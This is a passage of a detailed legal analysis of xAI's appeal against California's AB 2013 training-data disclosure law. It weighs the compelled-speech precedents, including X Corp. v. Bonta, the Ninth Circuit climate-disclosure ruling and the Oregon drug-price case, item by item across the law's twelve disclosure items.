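In its injunction motion, xAI argues that the exemptions for security, aviation and national defense use purpose as a proxy for viewpoint, since a developer may withhold information about the data behind a military model but not about the data behind a creative-writing model. This is unconvincing because the exemptions depend on what a system is used for, and the developer of an exempt system may hold any opinion. To show that purpose can be a proxy, xAI cites *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a Supreme Court case about billboards that the challengers lost.

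The other part concerns bias. xAI's motion quotes a California Senate analysis that refers to "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Judge Bernal's order, which The Volokh Conspiracy excerpts, attributes those words to the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, not a legislator. That doesn't fully answer xAI, because the same analysis separately lists helping to "identify and mitigate biases" as a benefit of transparency. Legislators clearly had bias in mind when they passed the bill, but the parties disagree about what kind of bias.

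Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says bias is a technical problem. A traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will be wrong about weekend traffic, and a medical imaging model trained only on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. xAI interprets the word politically. It argues that California is trying to influence the output of xAI's models by exposing their training data, and that developers may drop datasets they fear the state will consider biased.

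Judge Bernal accepted that some people will use the summaries to avoid models they think are politically slanted, but he saw this as a choice consumers are entitled to make. He found nothing in the statute suggesting a plan to regulate or censor models because of their data. The statute contains no standard for acceptable data, so xAI's theory depends on indirect pressure. Such an as-applied claim would be much stronger if xAI identified a dataset it had dropped or avoided because of the law.

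### Why both sides cite *X Corp. v. Bonta*

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, another Musk company challenged AB 587, a California transparency law that required large social media companies to report regularly to the attorney general on how they moderated content. The reports had to cover whether and how each company defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what it did about them. A district judge denied a preliminary injunction, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision for the reports on these categories. It found that the reports were not commercial speech and that requiring them would probably fail strict scrutiny.

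xAI is asking for the same result at the same stage of its case. Its motion points out that AB 587, too, dictated what a company had to disclose. California also gave a similar reason for the earlier law, which was to help consumers make informed decisions, and the Ninth Circuit found the reports "more extensive than necessary" for that.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology thinks the decision supports California, because the Ninth Circuit objected to forced opinions. A platform that has to say how it handles "disinformation" must describe its practices in the state's vocabulary and take a position on a contested political subject. The court said that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might well be commercial speech, but that its "opinions about and reasons for" those policies were a different kind of speech.

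Most of AB 2013's twelve items fall on the factual side of that line, including the number of data points in a dataset and the period when a company collected them. But item 2 (how the data serves the system) and item 9 (cleaning and modification) require the developer to state a purpose, and xAI treats both as requests for more than fact. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that there is no controversy about why developers clean data or what their systems are for.

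For most developers that is probably right. When Harbor Letters, the invented company from the previous section, writes that it removed duplicates to improve the model's writing, it isn't taking part in a political debate. But suppose a developer removes web pages because it considers them racist, or leaves out a group of news sites because it considers them unreliable. If it explained those choices fully under item 9, its answer would resemble the reasons that the Ninth Circuit protected in *X Corp.*

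Even then, California can respond that AB 2013 lets developers choose their own words, whereas AB 587 supplied the controversial categories. A general statement that filtering improved the quality of the model's responses might also satisfy the statute, though xAI complains that the statute doesn't make this clear. The Oregon drug-price case also helps the state, because the Ninth Circuit treated drugmakers' explanations of their prices as commercial speech. If the panel still objects to the two items on purposes, it could block enforcement of only those items against xAI, provided that it finds them separable from the rest of the statute.

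### *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*

Judge Bernal wrote that he "might be inclined" to find that the summaries meet the conditions for *Zauderer*. He chose *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom applied *Zauderer* outside laws against misleading advertising, and AB 2013 is even further from that setting. He wrote that "Plaintiff" asked for *Zauderer*, but he must have meant California.

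*Zauderer* involved an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court allowed the state to require him to say so. An advertiser has little constitutional interest in leaving out a fact that customers need to understand the advertisement.

xAI reads the decision as a rule for correcting misleading advertisements and nothing more. It also argues that *Central Hudson* is the wrong test for compelled speech, because the Supreme Court developed it for laws that restrict advertising. If both points are correct, strict scrutiny is the only test left for a company that is made to speak when it isn't advertising.

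#### *CTIA* and *NIFLA*

In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit rejected the reading of *Zauderer* that xAI now relies on. Berkeley required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. The court held that *Zauderer* applies to required commercial disclosures even when the government isn't trying to prevent deception, and that the government's interest only has to be more than trivial. That decision is California's best argument for the lenient test, and Judge Bernal's reason for not applying *Zauderer* is hard to reconcile with it.

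Both sides also cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that the centers would probably win. It refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. xAI cites the decision for the principle that compelling a particular message changes the content of a speaker's speech. But AB 2013 concerns the developer's own product, and developers write their own summaries.

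In *NIFLA*, the Court also said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". xAI's Supreme Court brief acknowledges the warnings in a footnote but doesn't mention the product disclosures, the part that would help California.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, because the Supreme Court mentioned *Zauderer* there without questioning its use for social media disclosures. This support is weak because the Court sent those cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the test applied.

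#### Factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome

AB 2013 would still have to meet *Zauderer*'s own conditions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that the summaries are factual because each answer is true unless the developer gets it wrong, and that a developer worried about misleading readers can add an explanation. The group contrasts the summaries with the warning in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring companies to give a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. Reputable sources disputed the scientific claim in that warning.

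Item 5, on copyright, comes closest to a public controversy, because authors and AI companies are fighting in court over whether developers may train on protected works. But it requires developers to disclose only whether their data includes such works. A developer can answer yes and still maintain that its training was lawful.

Under *Zauderer*, a burden matters mainly if it discourages protected speech. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit blocked San Francisco's health warnings for sugary drinks because they would have filled at least a fifth of each advertisement. A training-data summary has its own web page and takes no space from xAI's other speech. In its motion, xAI objects instead to the time and money needed to collect old records and to the loss of its secrets. The Knight Institute argues that xAI hasn't shown an undue burden on its speech, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology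 notes that the company has already published a summary without visible damage.

Under existing Ninth Circuit precedent, California has the better argument that *Zauderer* applies, at least to the items that don't involve purposes. But the panel may not need to decide the point. It could apply the harder test, *Central Hudson*, as the court did in the Oregon drug-price case, and say that a law that passes it would also pass *Zauderer*.

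### Does the law pass?

*Central Hudson* requires that a law be no more extensive than necessary. The Supreme Court explained in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989) that this means only a reasonable fit between the law's goal and its means, so the state doesn't have to choose the least restrictive option.

Judge Bernal was unsure whether the law met that standard. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. But he thought later evidence might show that high-level summaries have little practical value, or that AB 2013 requires more than consumers need. Because of this uncertainty, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win.

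That reasoning gives xAI a good argument on appeal, even if the summary is commercial speech. Judge Bernal himself wrote that under *Central Hudson* "the State must establish" that the law passes. In *Thalheimer v. City of San Diego* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that this burden also applies at the injunction stage. Once the challenger makes a colorable claim that a law threatens its speech, the government has to justify the law. Under that rule, the gaps in the record count against California. California's best reply is that common sense was enough to meet its burden. The Ninth Circuit relied on common sense in the Oregon case, over the objection that Oregon had no empirical evidence that its law lowered drug prices.

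#### Consumer curiosity

Judge Bernal noted that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial interest. In the best-known example, the federal appeals court in New York blocked a Vermont rule in 1996 that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont hadn't claimed that the hormone affected health, and the court held that shoppers' curiosity didn't justify forcing dairies to disclose its use.

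California told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. xAI sees no real difference between satisfying curiosity and giving consumers information they might find useful. It argues that if transparency is a valid goal in itself, every disclosure law would pass the free-speech test, because disclosure always produces transparency.

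The objection is persuasive when the state can't name a decision that the information would change. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology tries to name some. An investment adviser needs to know whether a model may have been trained on confidential information about public companies, because trading on that information could be illegal. A business may want to avoid a model that exposes it to copyright claims, and a hospital has to consider patient privacy. These examples all involve professional buyers, for whom the consequences of a bad choice are easiest to show.

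The group also lists public health, child safety and privacy among the state's interests, and legislative analyses of the bill do mention child abuse images and privacy. These interests are weightier than curiosity, but California may not be able to rely on all of them. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court said that judges applying *Central Hudson* may not substitute other interests for the ones a state puts forward, so an interest that appears only in an outside group's brief does little to help California.

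#### Judging a model by its results

xAI says consumers care about how well a model performs. It argues in its motion that test results from developers or outside certifiers are much more useful than information about datasets, which ordinary people lack the expertise to evaluate. The company already publishes "model cards", documents that report on how its models behave.

A group of AI researchers disputes this in a brief filed jointly with CAIDP and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argue that outputs alone can't reliably reveal several problems with training data. One is benchmark contamination, where the training data includes questions from a standard test. The model may then score well because it has seen the answers, which misleads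 buyers about its ability. This is a good answer to xAI, because how far buyers can trust the test results it recommends depends on how well the test data was kept out of the training data.

But AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose contamination, and a summary that lists "public web data" as a source won't reveal it. The law's usefulness has to come from the twelve items it does contain. For each one, the table gives a plausible use and the main weakness in its fit with the goal of informing consumers.

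| Items | How a consumer might use the answer | Weakness in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sources or owners) | A clinic checks whether a model trained on medical literature | Broad descriptions reveal little, while exact names help competitors |
| 2 (how the data serves the system's purpose) | A buyer sees whether the data suits the task | Developers can give an answer that fits any model, and a fuller one may reveal strategy |
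| 3 (number of data points) | A buyer compares the scale of two models | More data doesn't necessarily make a better model |
| 4 (types of data) | A buyer checks for audio, images or a particular kind of text | The product's own description may cover this |
| 5 and 6 (intellectual property, purchases and licenses) | A business considers its copyright risk | Almost every large model contains protected works, so a bare yes doesn't separate them |
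| 7 and 8 (personal and aggregate consumer information) | A user decides whether to trust the developer on privacy | The answer doesn't identify whose information it is |
| 9 (cleaning and modification) | A buyer checks whether the developer removed personal details | The developer must also state its purpose |
| 10 (collection period) | A user sees how current the model's knowledge may be | One long period covering many datasets is hard to interpret |
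| 11 (dates of first use) | Few obvious uses for an ordinary consumer | The answer is more useful to a copyright owner preparing a lawsuit |
| 12 (synthetic data) | A technical buyer looks for data that may repeat another model's mistakes | A yes doesn't show how much synthetic data the developer used |

Item 11 is the hardest to defend as consumer information. Items 4, 7 and 10 are much easier to defend because many users would see their subjects as relevant. A judge applying *Central Hudson* could find the overall fit reasonable despite one or two weak items.

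A bigger difficulty for California is deciding how much detail to say the summaries must contain. The state defends AB 2013 as a modest requirement for high-level information, but a very general summary helps consumers less. For example, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says that parents could learn whether a chatbot's developer used datasets known to contain child sexual abuse images. Researchers have found such images in several well-known datasets, but parents could learn that a developer used one of them only if the summary named it. Emphasizing benefits that depend on this much detail would strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim.

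xAI adds that the law covers models released since 2022 even if hardly anyone still uses them. That is a fair criticism, but old summaries also require no new work once a developer has posted them, unless it substantially changes the model.

AB 2013 should pass *Zauderer* comfortably if the panel accepts general summaries as sufficient. Under *Central Hudson*, California is still more likely than not to win, but xAI has real arguments about the missing evidence and the weaker items. Under strict scrutiny, the state would probably lose. Preventing the sexual exploitation of children is a compelling interest, but a law narrowly tailored to it would require disclosures about sexual images of children, not the number of tokens in a dataset.

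### The hearing on 18 November

At oral argument, Judge Forrest asked California's lawyers where the state's power to demand information would end, the same concern xAI raised with its examples about handbags and bankers. Her question matters because California's case depends mostly on its broad definition of commercial speech. If that definition covers any information that might influence a buyer, it hardly limits what the state can demand.

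Existing decisions provide several possible limits. The disclosure might have to concern the product itself, which would protect the bankers' hours from forced disclosure. *X Corp.* suggests that the disclosure must not require opinions on controversial subjects, and under the rule against mere curiosity, the state needs a better reason than public interest in the answer. A panel could adopt these limits and still uphold AB 2013.

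Judge Forrest's question therefore doesn't show how she will vote, and hers is only one of three votes. Judges often ask hard questions of the side they expect to support, because they want help writing a decision that won't reach too far in later cases.

Earlier hearings on California disclosure laws suggest that judges' questions are a better guide to their concerns than to who will win. In July 2024 the Ninth Circuit heard *X Corp.* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a challenge to a children's online safety law, on the same day. EPIC reported that the judges in *NetChoice* doubted whether the lower court had used the right standard for a facial challenge. A month later, the court sent much of the case back for that reason, but it kept the block on a requirement that companies report on risks to children, which someone listening only for those doubts might not have expected.

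According to Akin Gump's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261?*, the judges at a January 2026 hearing on California's climate-reporting laws kept returning to the requirement that companies report emissions from their suppliers and customers. The court ruled ten months later, on 9 November. In *X Corp.*, it ruled less than two months after the hearing, so the time since xAI's hearing does not indicate how the court will rule.

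### Who filed briefs

Four briefs supporting California have received public attention:

- Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed with 18 other organizations, nine scholars and one other individual, as its staff explain in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*. The organizations work on child safety, consumer protection and AI accountability. One of them accuses xAI of wanting AI to be the only product exempt from ordinary labeling rules, in Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *S.T.O.P. Defends California's AI Transparency Law*.
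- The Knight First Amendment Institute asks the court to affirm Judge Bernal on the speech claim.
- CAIDP filed with the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and the AI researchers who discuss benchmark contamination.
- The AI Coalition for Data Integrity wrote a brief that Open Markets Institute (2026) joined. It relies on the government's long-standing authority to require factual disclosures about products, and the institute adds that transparency can expose market concentration.

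Before the July deadline, CAIDP also said that the Center for Investigative Reporting and a New York University law clinic representing intellectual property scholars planned to file in support of California.

No brief supporting xAI has appeared in public coverage of the appeal. Federal rules normally give an appellant's supporters seven days after its opening brief to file, so any such brief would probably be on the court's docket by 22 May. In *X Corp.*, by contrast, Law360 lists filings from the US Chamber of Commerce, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, among others. The number of briefs doesn't decide an appeal, but if none was filed for xAI, the panel has heard the case against AB 2013 almost entirely from a company with trade secrets to protect, rather than from civil liberties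 groups worried about compelled speech in general.

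## Two disclosure cases that may decide the appeal

Two recent Ninth Circuit decisions will probably influence the xAI panel more than any others. On 9 November 2026, nine days before xAI's hearing, the court allowed one part of California's climate-reporting laws and found that the rest probably violates the First Amendment. The Oregon drug-price decision, from August 2025, supplied the broad definition of commercial speech that Judge Bernal relied on. The Supreme Court is considering whether to review that decision. Both decisions help California defend most of AB 2013, but the climate-disclosure ruling gives xAI some new arguments about particular items.

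### What the climate-disclosure ruling decided

The case concerns two laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. It divides those emissions into three groups, or "scopes":

- Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls. A large bakery chain would report the gas it burns in its ovens.
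- Scope 2 covers energy the company buys and uses, such as the electricity for the chain's shops.
- Scope 3 covers other emissions connected to the business, from tractors on the wheat farms to customers' toasters.

SB 261 has a lower revenue threshold, $500 million, and requires companies to report every two years on the financial risks climate change poses to them. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

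The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued to stop both laws. Like xAI, they asked a federal judge in the Central District for a preliminary injunction, and he refused. The Ninth Circuit reversed part of that refusal in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Stempel (2026), reporting for Reuters, calls the ruling a partial victory for the challengers, although the headline, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, suggests a complete defeat for the state.

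| Duty | Commercial speech? | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 (SB 253) | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably constitutional |
| Scope 3 (SB 253) | No | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-risk reports (SB 261) | No | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority. Judge Mark Bennett agreed with part of the result and dissented from the rest.

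#### Scopes 1 and 2

The majority found that these reports contain facts about a company's own operations and bear on "capital transactions", meaning decisions about investing in the company. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's statement that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets". High emissions may be a sign of lower returns for an investor. The majority also noted that companies don't have to accept blame for their emissions or endorse California's climate policy.

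California offered three interests to satisfy intermediate scrutiny, and the court accepted two. One was reducing information asymmetries, where a company knows something important that its investors don't. The other was reducing emissions, and the court credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where companies had to report Scopes 1 and 2.

The third interest was preventing misleading speech. California argued that some companies present themselves as greener than they are. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court found too little evidence that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. The court also did not think that using green branding while lobbying against climate legislation was inherently misleading.

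The challengers also argued that California should have applied the law only to public companies or estimated emissions itself. The court rejected both arguments because intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the state to choose the least restrictive option.

#### Scope 3

The majority held that Scope 3 reports are not commercial speech because they are about what other businesses and people do, which makes them "insufficiently tethered to the reporting entity's own operations and capital transactions." A Scope 3 report can still be as factual as a Scope 1 report, since both consist of numbers.

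The reports then probably failed strict scrutiny for three reasons. First, a company must either collect the data from other businesses or rely on substitutes such as industry averages, and the court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement. Second, it considered the link between Scope 3 emissions and investment decisions too weak. Third, California had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. The state could instead encourage voluntary reports or publish its own estimates, although those alternatives hadn't been enough to defeat the Scope 1 and 2 requirements under the easier test.

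#### Climate-risk reports

SB 261 covers companies' own businesses, but it requires much more than facts. A company has to predict how future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation might affect it, and assess how climate change should influence its strategy. The majority called these "subjective ideological assessments" and said the law made companies answer a "speculative and contested policy question". California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

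### Where AB 2013's items fall

Under the ruling, a required disclosure is easier to defend if it reports facts about the company's own operations that bear on a transaction than if it concerns other people's conduct or asks for predictions and value judgments. The table applies this distinction to AB 2013's twelve items.

| Items | Best argument that they resemble Scopes 1 and 2 | Best argument that they resemble Scope 3 or SB 261 | Likelier side |
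|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sources or owners) | The developer chose where to get its data | It may not know who owns the contents of millions of web pages | Scopes 1 and 2, since the statute accepts sources instead of owners |
| 2 (how the data serves the system's purpose) | The answer describes the developer's own product | It explains a strategy, which goes beyond reporting a fact | Scopes 1 and 2, if a plain answer is enough |
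| 3 and 4 (number and types of data points) | The developer can count and inspect its own files | Broad ranges and estimates may tell buyers little | Scopes 1 and 2 |
| 5 (intellectual property) | It asks what the datasets contain, without asking whether the developer broke the law | The answer depends on other people's legal rights | Scopes 1 and 2, but less clearly |
| 6 (purchases and licenses) | The developer knows its own contracts | Dealings with suppliers may not matter to customers | Scopes 1 and 2 |
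| 7 and 8 (personal and aggregate consumer information) | The developer can examine the data it holds | The information is about other people | Scopes 1 and 2 |
| 9 (cleaning and modification, with their purpose) | The developer did the processing itself | Stating the purpose may mean defending a contested choice | Scopes 1 and 2 for the processing, uncertain for the purpose |
| 10 (collection period) | It is a historical fact about data the developer used | A supplier may have collected the data and kept the dates | Scopes 1 and 2 |
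| 11 (dates of first use) | The developer's own records contain the answer | The date hardly affects a decision to use the product | Scopes 1 and 2 on the facts, but with the weakest link to a transaction |
| 12 (synthetic data) | The developer knows whether it generated data, and explaining why is optional | Few ordinary buyers would use the answer | Scopes 1 and 2 |

#### Is training data like Scope 3?

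xAI's most ambitious argument from the ruling would be that most training data comes from other people, as Scope 3 emissions do. Strangers wrote the web pages, took the photographs and typed the posts that developers collect. If a summary is mainly about them, it isn't about xAI's own operations.

Scope 2 is the better comparison. The bakery chain chooses to buy electricity from someone else's power station and uses it to make bread, much as a developer obtains data that others produced and uses it to make a model. AB 2013 covers the data the developer used, which has been in the developer's possession, whereas the bakery chain never has its customers' toasters.

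The comparison with Scope 3 is stronger when a developer builds on someone else's model. Harbor Letters, the invented company that helps tenants write to landlords, can count its own 42,000 charity letters. But it has never seen the data used to train its base model, so it would have to ask the original developer or guess, which troubled the court about Scope 3. This gives California a reason to read the statute as requiring a developer to describe only the data it used itself. xAI gains little from this example because it hasn't alleged that it builds on other developers' systems.

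Item 5 is less clear. A developer can easily say that a large collection of web pages includes copyrighted works, because almost any such collection does. Sorting every page by its legal status would depend on information that others hold, as Scope 3 reports do. The statute requires developers to say only whether their datasets include protected material or are entirely in the public domain, so California can avoid this problem by accepting a simple answer.

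#### Do any items ask for opinions?

AB 2013 does not require developers to make predictions. A training-data law modeled on SB 261 might require them to forecast how copyright rulings will affect their business, or to explain how concern about bias should change their choice of data. Such a law would be much harder to defend. The same distinction matters for state laws that require developers to assess future risks.

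The purpose part of item 9 comes closest to the problem, because a developer that removed sites for their political content might have to state a value judgment. The climate-disclosure ruling supports the argument xAI already makes here from *X Corp. v. Bonta*, and California can again answer that a short technical explanation is enough.

#### The link to a transaction

xAI has another argument that applies to all twelve items. The court linked emissions to money, because they may affect what an investor earns. California has no comparable evidence that people choose AI models by their training data.

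The state can reply that training data is more directly linked to the customer's decision, because it is part of how the company made the product the customer is considering. Emissions matter to an investor only because they may later affect the company's finances. A law firm deciding whether to use Grok might reasonably ask whether it was trained on copyrighted data.

This argument is strong for items such as personal information and the collection period, but weak for item 11, the dates of first use. If the panel examines AB 2013 item by item, as the court did with the parts of SB 253, item 11 could be at risk even though it is purely factual.

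### What else the ruling changes

The court treated Scope 1 and 2 emissions reports as commercial speech, even though they offer nothing for sale. The ruling makes it much harder for xAI to argue that speech is commercial only if it proposes a transaction.

It also offers an answer to Judge Forrest's question about the limits of the state's power. California could accept the limits that defeated Scope 3 and SB 261 and still defend AB 2013. Under those limits, a state couldn't treat every fact that might interest a customer as commercial speech.

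As WilmerHale notes, the court applied intermediate scrutiny to Scopes 1 and 2 without deciding whether California could rely on the more lenient *Zauderer* test. The xAI panel could do the same if it thinks AB 2013 passes *Central Hudson*.

The climate ruling helps California answer the charge that AB 2013 only satisfies curiosity. The majority accepted reducing information asymmetries, a goal close to transparency, as a substantial state interest. But it was considering investors with money at stake, so xAI can still argue that ordinary chatbot users need less protection.

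The ruling's treatment of evidence is more useful to xAI. California had studies showing that Scope 1 and 2 reporting was followed by lower emissions, but it lost on misleading speech because its record was too thin. xAI can argue that the gaps Judge Bernal found in the evidence for AB 2013 should likewise count against the state, though California can still rely on common sense, as Oregon did.

If the panel applies strict scrutiny, however, the earlier ruling hurts California, because the court treated voluntary reporting as a less restrictive alternative to both the Scope 3 requirement and SB 261. xAI could make the same argument against AB 2013 by pointing to the model cards it already publishes.

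### Whether the climate-disclosure ruling will stand

xAI filed its reply brief on 4 September, two months before the climate-disclosure ruling, so the briefs couldn't discuss it. Federal appeals rules allow either side to draw new decisions to the judges' attention in a letter of up to 350 words. Public coverage of the xAI appeal reports no such letter and no exchange about the ruling at the hearing. The panel has to follow the ruling whether or not either side mentioned it, because published Ninth Circuit opinions bind later panels as soon as the court issues them.

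The challengers or California could ask for rehearing en banc, in which eleven Ninth Circuit judges would decide the case again. WilmerHale expected a petition to be due around 23 November and thought further review likely because the panel was divided. The Dispute Index, in an account updated on 23 November, listed rehearing as a possibility but reported no petition. The court can extend the deadline, so a petition could still be filed later.

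If the court grants rehearing, the November opinion will no longer be binding precedent. The xAI panel would then have to rely more heavily on *X Corp.* and the Oregon case, or wait for the eleven judges to rule.

The Ninth Circuit also sent back to the trial judge the question of whether Scope 3 is severable, meaning whether the rest of SB 253 can operate without it. If it can't, Morrison Foerster expects an injunction to cover the whole law, including the Scope 1 and 2 reports the Ninth Circuit had just allowed. AB 2013 could face the same problem if the xAI panel objects to only one or two items. California would then have to show that the legislature would have wanted the remaining items on their own.

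### The Oregon drug-price case

Oregon's drug-price law dates from 2018. A manufacturer has to file a report if one of its drugs costs at least $100 for a month's supply and its price has risen by 10% or more over the previous year. The report covers several kinds of information:

- the size of the increase and the factors behind it;
- the costs of making, marketing and distributing the drug;
- its sales revenue and profit;
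- the highest prices that buyers in other countries paid.

Manufacturers of expensive new drugs must also explain how they set the price. The reports go to the Department of Consumer and Business Services, which publishes information from them on its website. Oregon has a procedure for withholding trade secrets but can still disclose them if the public interest requires it. The Ninth Circuit also rejected a takings claim over that exception.

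Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry group that challenged the law, won in the trial court. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 August 2025, with Judge Carlos Bea dissenting in part.

The majority treated the reports as commercial speech because they give product-specific information connected to sales. In them, a drugmaker states what it charged for a particular drug, what the drug cost to make and why the price went up, not its general views on health care. The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted Oregon's interest in reducing an information asymmetry. The patients and insurers who pay for a drug usually don't know the manufacturer's costs or its reasons for raising the price.

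Both points help California. Most of the disclosures AB 2013 requires concern the data behind a particular AI system, so they are product-specific too. The information asymmetry may be even greater, since people can learn so little about the training data from a finished model.

The Oregon decision also gives California its best answer on items 2 and 9. Explaining why a developer removed duplicates from a dataset seems no more political than explaining why a manufacturer raised a price.

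But unlike price, which is the central term of a sale, training data isn't a term at all. A patient who pays $400 for a drug that cost $300 last year has an obvious interest in knowing why the price rose. xAI can accept that a state may ask for this explanation and still deny that the same reasoning covers every fact about how a company makes a product. California has to rely on the Oregon decision's broader language about information connected to transactions. The climate-disclosure ruling now supports a similarly broad reading, at least for facts about a company's own operations.

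#### Reporting to an agency and posting in public

xAI also distinguishes the Oregon case by its audience. Drugmakers report to a state agency, while AB 2013 makes developers address the public on their own websites. Governments need information from companies in order to regulate them, and few people would think that a company endorses a message because it filled in a government form. A page on xAI's website looks more like the company's own speech.

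Judge Bernal accepted the distinction but still denied xAI an injunction, because he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech. The distinction therefore helps xAI only if the company first persuades the Ninth Circuit that the summaries aren't commercial speech.

The distinction is also less sharp in practice. Oregon's agency publishes what drugmakers report, so the public is an intended audience. The reports in *X Corp.* went to California's attorney general, but that didn't save the law.

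xAI could point out that the climate results fit its theory. SB 253 companies send their emissions reports to the state or to a reporting organization, and the court allowed two of the three scopes. SB 261 requires companies to post their risk reports on their own websites, and the court found it probably unconstitutional. But Scope 3 reports would have gone to the same place as Scope 1 reports, and they failed anyway. The reasons that WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster describe concern the content of the reports and their link to transactions, which makes the method of publication a weak explanation for the results.

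### The Oregon case in the Supreme Court

On 23 October 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the Oregon case, and on 20 February 2026, PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to take it. The Supreme Court case is No. 25-1018, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, named after the official who now heads the Oregon agency.

The U.S. Supreme Court's official docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026), shows that in an earlier filing, No. 25A806, PhRMA only asked for 30 more days to file its petition. Justice Elena Kagan granted the extra time on 12 January. One amicus brief mistakenly describes that filing as an application for a stay, which would have suspended the Ninth Circuit's decision. The Supreme Court did not suspend the decision or express any view of it.

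Oregon at first chose not to respond to the petition, as states often do when they expect the Court to reject a case. The justices were due to consider it on 17 April. xAI filed its brief in support of PhRMA on 26 March, and four days later the Court asked Oregon for a response. The request means that at least one justice wanted to look more closely, though the timing doesn't show that xAI's brief caused it. Oregon asked for an extension until 12 June and got one until 29 May.

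On 22 June, the Court asked for the views of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there. This is a stronger sign of interest because the Court hears only about 1% of the petitions it receives, but has historically taken roughly a third of those on which it asks for the Solicitor General's views. It also usually follows the government's recommendation.

That recommendation is hard to predict. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, so the administration has a reason to want a narrow definition of commercial speech. But Trump has also ordered federal agencies to make health care prices more transparent, and a broad ruling for PhRMA could make price disclosure requirements harder to defend.

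The Solicitor General's brief is the next document to look for on the docket. It has no fixed deadline, but when the Court makes a request in June, the office often responds by early December. The justices can then decide in January whether to hear the case.

### How Supreme Court review could affect xAI

If the Court agrees by about mid-January 2027 to hear the case, it could hold argument in April and decide by early July. A later grant would probably move the argument to autumn 2027 and could delay the decision until summer 2028.

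The Oregon decision would remain binding in the Ninth Circuit in the meantime, so the xAI panel could rule without waiting, and it might if it can decide the appeal on narrower grounds. But judges sometimes hold a case when the Supreme Court is about to answer its main question. Here both sides are arguing about what counts as commercial speech, so waiting would be reasonable.

Waiting would favor California because AB 2013 stays in force. xAI could ask the Ninth Circuit to suspend enforcement against it until the panel rules. The climate challengers obtained such an order against SB 261 in November 2025, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*, and then withdrew a similar request to the Supreme Court. Their reporting deadline was only weeks away, whereas xAI has already posted a summary, so it would have to explain what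 further disclosure it faces and why the harm is urgent.

If the panel rules first, the losing side can ask the Supreme Court to review that ruling too. The justices could hold the request until they decide the Oregon case. They might then cancel the panel's ruling and send the appeal back for a new decision, without hearing argument from xAI or California. Lawyers call this a GVR, for "grant, vacate and remand". Either side could lose a victory this way, although the panel might reach the same result again.

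What happens next would depend on why the Court ruled as it did:

- **The Court adopts xAI's definition of commercial speech.** Strict scrutiny would probably apply to AB 2013, and California would probably lose. The part of the climate-disclosure ruling that allows Scope 1 and 2 reports would be in trouble too.
- **It rejects only Oregon's demand for explanations of prices.** Most of AB 2013 could survive, because most items ask for facts. Items 2 and 9 would become much harder to defend.
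- **It upholds Oregon's law because prices are terms of a sale.** That would help California less than it might seem, since xAI could argue that training data is different.
- **It upholds the law because the reports give buyers useful facts about a product.** California would have a strong basis for defending AB 2013.

The Court may also decline to hear the Oregon case. That would leave the Ninth Circuit's decision in place, but it wouldn't mean the justices agreed with it. xAI could still ask them to consider the same question in its own case. The company would then have to explain why a state may require an ingredient list for bread but not a summary of the data used to train a chatbot.

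## The trade-secret and vagueness claims

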